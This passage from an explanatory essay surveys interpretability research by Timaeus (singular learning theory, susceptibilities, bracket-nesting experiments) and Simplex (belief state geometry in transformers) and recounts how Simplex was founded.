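Timaeus has also used the theory to control what a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how a material responds to a small disturbance, such as a weak magnetic field. They estimated how each part of a network would respond if a given piece of text became slightly more common in the training data. They then worked backwards from the structure they wanted to the data that should produce it.

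They first targeted the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier. They trained 16 models with 3 million parameters each, giving the relevant text zero, one, two or four times its usual weight. With zero weight, the circuit almost never formed. With four times the weight, it formed earlier in training, and the models often had three attention heads doing the copying instead of the usual one or two. The zero-weight result is not surprising, since training does little to teach a network a pattern that no longer affects its loss.

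The other experiment is more convincing. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. A network could fit the training data either by checking the nesting or by just counting whether there were as many opening as closing brackets. They tested the networks on wrongly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a score near 1 meant that a network had learned nesting and a score near 0 that it had learned counting.

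| Training data (100 networks each) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added strings chosen to favour counting | 0.004 |
| With added strings chosen to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both rules gave the same answer for every added string, so the new data did not directly tell the networks which rule was right. Wang and Murfet chose some of the strings to favour nesting by raising λ for counting. These strings did favour nesting, but λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. Developers who wanted to prevent a dangerous trait would need to understand an intervention better than this before relying on it. Wang and Murfet say that the link between their measurements and safety still needs study. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) takes a step towards this by using susceptibilities to reduce bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

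The most demanding test came from outside Timaeus. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether a network's geometry shows which of its parts matter for a task. They studied how Pythia-1B predicted closing brackets at 154 points in its training. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a bracket circuit by intervening on them, without using geometry. Then they compared how tightly the task constrained each component's parameters with how much switching that component off changed the predictions.

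At the end of training, the ranking by estimated λ correlated fairly well with the ranking by importance (0.64). On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, although the researchers had not identified a circuit for that setting. They also followed the components through training by measuring the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises around the trained parameters. Changes in a component's curvature typically had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was 0.50 when they replaced the component's own importance with the median for the whole model, so curvature mostly followed a general trend. Other measures were better at picking out individual components.

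Ji and colleagues also raise two problems for the theory's use in practice. The standard way of estimating λ moved the parameters so far that the model's predictions changed, so it no longer measured the solution that training had found. When they kept the parameters close enough to preserve the predictions, the theory's contribution beyond ordinary curvature, which statisticians had used long before anyone applied singular learning theory to neural networks, was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. They tested only one model on one artificial task, but the result casts doubt on whether monitoring language models requires the more advanced geometry.

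### How much of the biology is method?

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) makes the most use of biology. Biologists measure which genes are active in each cell of an embryo and plot the cells on a map, with similar ones close together. Wang, Baker and colleagues mapped pieces of text in the same way, using the susceptibilities of the model's 16 attention heads in place of gene activity. They repeated this at several points in training to see how the map developed.

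The map showed the induction circuit forming and a cluster that nobody had noticed before, named the "spacing fin". It sorted spaces and line breaks by how many came before them. Wang and Murfet later removed long runs of spaces from the training data, and the fin lost its shape. When they added long runs of closing braces, a new fin formed for those. Embryologists also learn about development by interfering with it, so the comparison with biology led to useful experiments.

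Other parts of the comparison are only vocabulary. The "body plan" is the layout of a statistical plot, and its "head" and "tail" are the two ends of the direction in which the data vary most. The software that draws the map works on any kind of data. Wang and Murfet call the chemical signals that guide an embryo's growth a "useful analogy" for their choice of training data. The predictions about the bracket rules depend on the mathematics of free energy, but none of these results depends on a fact about living things.

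Biology could contribute more if networks turn out to have similar internal structures. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that biology is possible as a science because every mouse has the same organs in the same places, and they hoped that networks would be similarly consistent. Wang and colleagues found much the same layout in four models that had the same design and training text, and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. This result doesn't show whether networks with different designs or training text would also share a layout.

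## A theory from physics tested on transformers

Computational mechanics describes what any solution must contain to predict its data as well as possible, whereas singular learning theory is about which solution a network settles on. Crutchfield and his colleagues developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Sarah Marzen, Teixeira, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riechers used it to predict the pattern that should appear inside small transformers, and then found that pattern.

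### Why predicting is harder than generating

The theory treats a stream of data as the output of a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several states. At each step the model emits a token (in language data, a word or part of a word) and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

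The simplest example in the paper emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states: about to emit 0, about to emit 1, and about to emit a random bit. A machine generating the data only has to track its current state. An observer who starts watching partway through has to infer the state from the tokens, even if they know the cycle. Their belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, written η.

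The observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order above. Suppose they then see a 1. The process can't have been about to emit 0, and it is twice as likely to have been about to emit 1 as to emit a random bit, because a random bit is 1 only half the time. The process has also moved on a step, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). Suppose a 0 comes next. Either the process was about to emit 0, with probability 1/3, or it was about to emit a random bit that happened to be 0, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. These are equally likely, so after another step the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

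The general rule for a new token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

T(x) is a table of the probabilities that a process in one state emits x and moves to another. Multiplying η by T(x) gives, for each state, the probability of seeing x and ending up there. The **1** at the end is a column of ones that adds up these probabilities, and dividing by the total makes the new belief sum to 1. In the first step above, ηT(1) is (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, and dividing by 1/2 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3).

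| Tokens seen | Belief | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that a 1 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |

The first and last beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the tokens after it. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two beliefs and would make worse predictions one step later. A network trained only to predict the next token should therefore still retain information about later ones. Predicting the process also requires tracking more states than generating it does, because the process has three states but an observer can pass through seven different beliefs about it.

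For some processes the number of beliefs is infinite. A belief about three states consists of three numbers that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues predicted that the arrangement of these points would also appear in the residual stream, the vector of internal activity that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

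### The 2024 experiments

Shai and colleagues first trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in the same state, and each state produces a different token most often. The possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then recorded the trained transformer's 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every possible input, and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When they plotted the results in the triangle, the predicted fractal appeared.

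A regression on 64 numbers might produce the desired shape by chance, so they ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. The fractal was also absent early in training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

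Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because an observer's belief about it can be worked out from the next-token probabilities alone, which the network has to represent anyway to produce its output. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

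No single layer represented all the beliefs well, but the layers combined did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The comparison slightly favors the beliefs, since Shai and colleagues had fitted the regression to them. But a network that kept only its next-token predictions could not have matched the beliefs so closely.

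The theory doesn't require a network to represent beliefs in this linear form. At a hackathon in June 2024, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Researchers have found in experiments that ordinary training does produce a linear representation, but this might not hold for other networks.

These were very small networks trained on artificial data with two or three possible tokens, while language models have more than 50,000. Shai and colleagues also had not tested whether the networks used the beliefs. A regression can extract information that has no effect on the output. The beliefs needed to predict natural language perfectly would have far more dimensions than any residual stream, so a language model would have to compress them.

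### How networks compute and use beliefs

The update rule processes tokens in order, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference. Attention estimates how much each earlier token would change the belief if it were the only token seen, and adds up the changes. In one network, the weight given to a token fell by 45% with each step further back. Adding the changes gives a fractal of the wrong shape, because the combined effect of several tokens is not the sum of their separate effects. The next part of the layer corrects the shape. The attention weights that Piotrowski and colleagues derived from the theory closely matched those in the trained network.

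*Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), suggests how a network might fit many beliefs into a limited space. The researchers combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens, without marking which part came from which process. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two per process, or 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity.

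They then added noise, so that tracking the processes separately would lose some information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions at first and expanded only later in training. If natural language is also made up of nearly independent parts, tracking them separately could let a large model use far fewer dimensions. But these experiments have the same weakness as Mess3, because the belief about each process can be worked out from the probabilities of its next output.

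There is now direct evidence that small transformers use such beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. They then replaced a transformer's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those the new belief should produce, though the method did not work for every process they tried. Rosas, the PIBBSS affiliate, co-authored both this paper and the one on factored representations.

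### Large models and natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each one sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were designed for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. After reading enough letters, the language models represented the correct beliefs, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

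Some of that score is easy to achieve. For most of the processes they examined closely, the regression did surprisingly well even on sequences in which no letter depended on the ones before it. The models' predictions were also less impressive than the R² values. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs inside the models. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the predictions shifted to match the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. But changing a belief usually also changes the next-token probabilities it contains, so it is still unclear whether large models use the rest of the belief to predict later tokens, which is what distinguishes the theory from a simpler explanation.

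*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to natural language than strings of random letters, hiding a known process in ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

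The new network represented beliefs about the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text that jumped between directions at random scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 from having learned how the directions follow one another. The new network also arranged the eight directions in a ring, which is a stronger result. Out of 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best in the new network but not in the control networks.

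Nobody knows the hidden process behind real text, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026), with support from Simplex, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. The method had already found all five hidden processes in a small test network. But separate features can form a triangle without representing a belief, so Levinson checked whether a position in the shape predicted the model's output better than any single feature did. Of the 13 most promising groups, 5 passed on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

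Levinson then tried to steer the model's writing by moving its activity towards one corner of a shape. The best group, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The best group had passed the prediction test only near the corners of the triangle, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson could not interpret the other four successful groups clearly enough to include them in the steering test. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They are the only ones here that concern a large model processing ordinary text.

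None of these experiments involved dangerous behaviour. Simplex's founders hope that knowing how a model's internal structure relates to its behaviour will help people predict what it does in unfamiliar situations. In its 2024 funding proposal, Simplex acknowledged that the theory most naturally applies to optimal predictors, which real models are not, and that the details of a network's design might matter more than the structure of its data.

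### How Simplex began

In episode 36 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Shai and Riechers described how they came to work together. Shai had admired computational mechanics for years without finding a use for it in neuroscience. Shai met Gietelink Oldenziel at an event for rationalists, and they began to discuss whether the theory could apply to neural networks. In October 2022 they published an essay, *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon*, as background for later posts on Crutchfield's work. Gietelink Oldenziel said in a comment that they had insisted on keeping it short for a general audience, while Shai had wanted to add many academic caveats.

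Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to Riechers, who had done a PhD with Crutchfield, to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought this sounded crazy. The theory is about systems that change over time, while a transformer passes information straight from input to output. Gietelink Oldenziel persuaded Riechers that it was worth thinking about how a network's activity changes as it moves through a text. Riechers recalled realising later why this was important, which Gietelink Oldenziel had never quite explained. Shai contacted Marzen, who had defined the Mess3 process with Crutchfield, and the four of them started to meet.

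This supports PIBBSS's claim that Gietelink Oldenziel brought Riechers into AI safety. Gietelink Oldenziel saw the promise of computational mechanics for AI before Riechers did and connected the two founders, but did not introduce either of them to the field. It is unclear which parts of the 2024 paper Gietelink Oldenziel worked on.

According to Shai's April 2024 post about the results, the work began with a Lightspeed Grant and continued while Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers spent part of that time at MATS and gave up the prospect of a tenured job in Spain. In the same post, Shai announced that the two had funding to start Simplex, three months before Gietelink Oldenziel joined the PIBBSS board. Simplex, PIBBSS and Apart, another organisation, then held the June hackathon, where eight teams worked on Simplex's research questions. Shai said that PIBBSS had helped both founders a great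 deal in starting Simplex. The Astera Institute, a science funder, has since taken over much of that support and describes Simplex as its largest effort to make AI safer by understanding intelligence. By July 2025 Simplex had itself mentored PIBBSS fellows, according to its *Simplex Progress Report* (2025).
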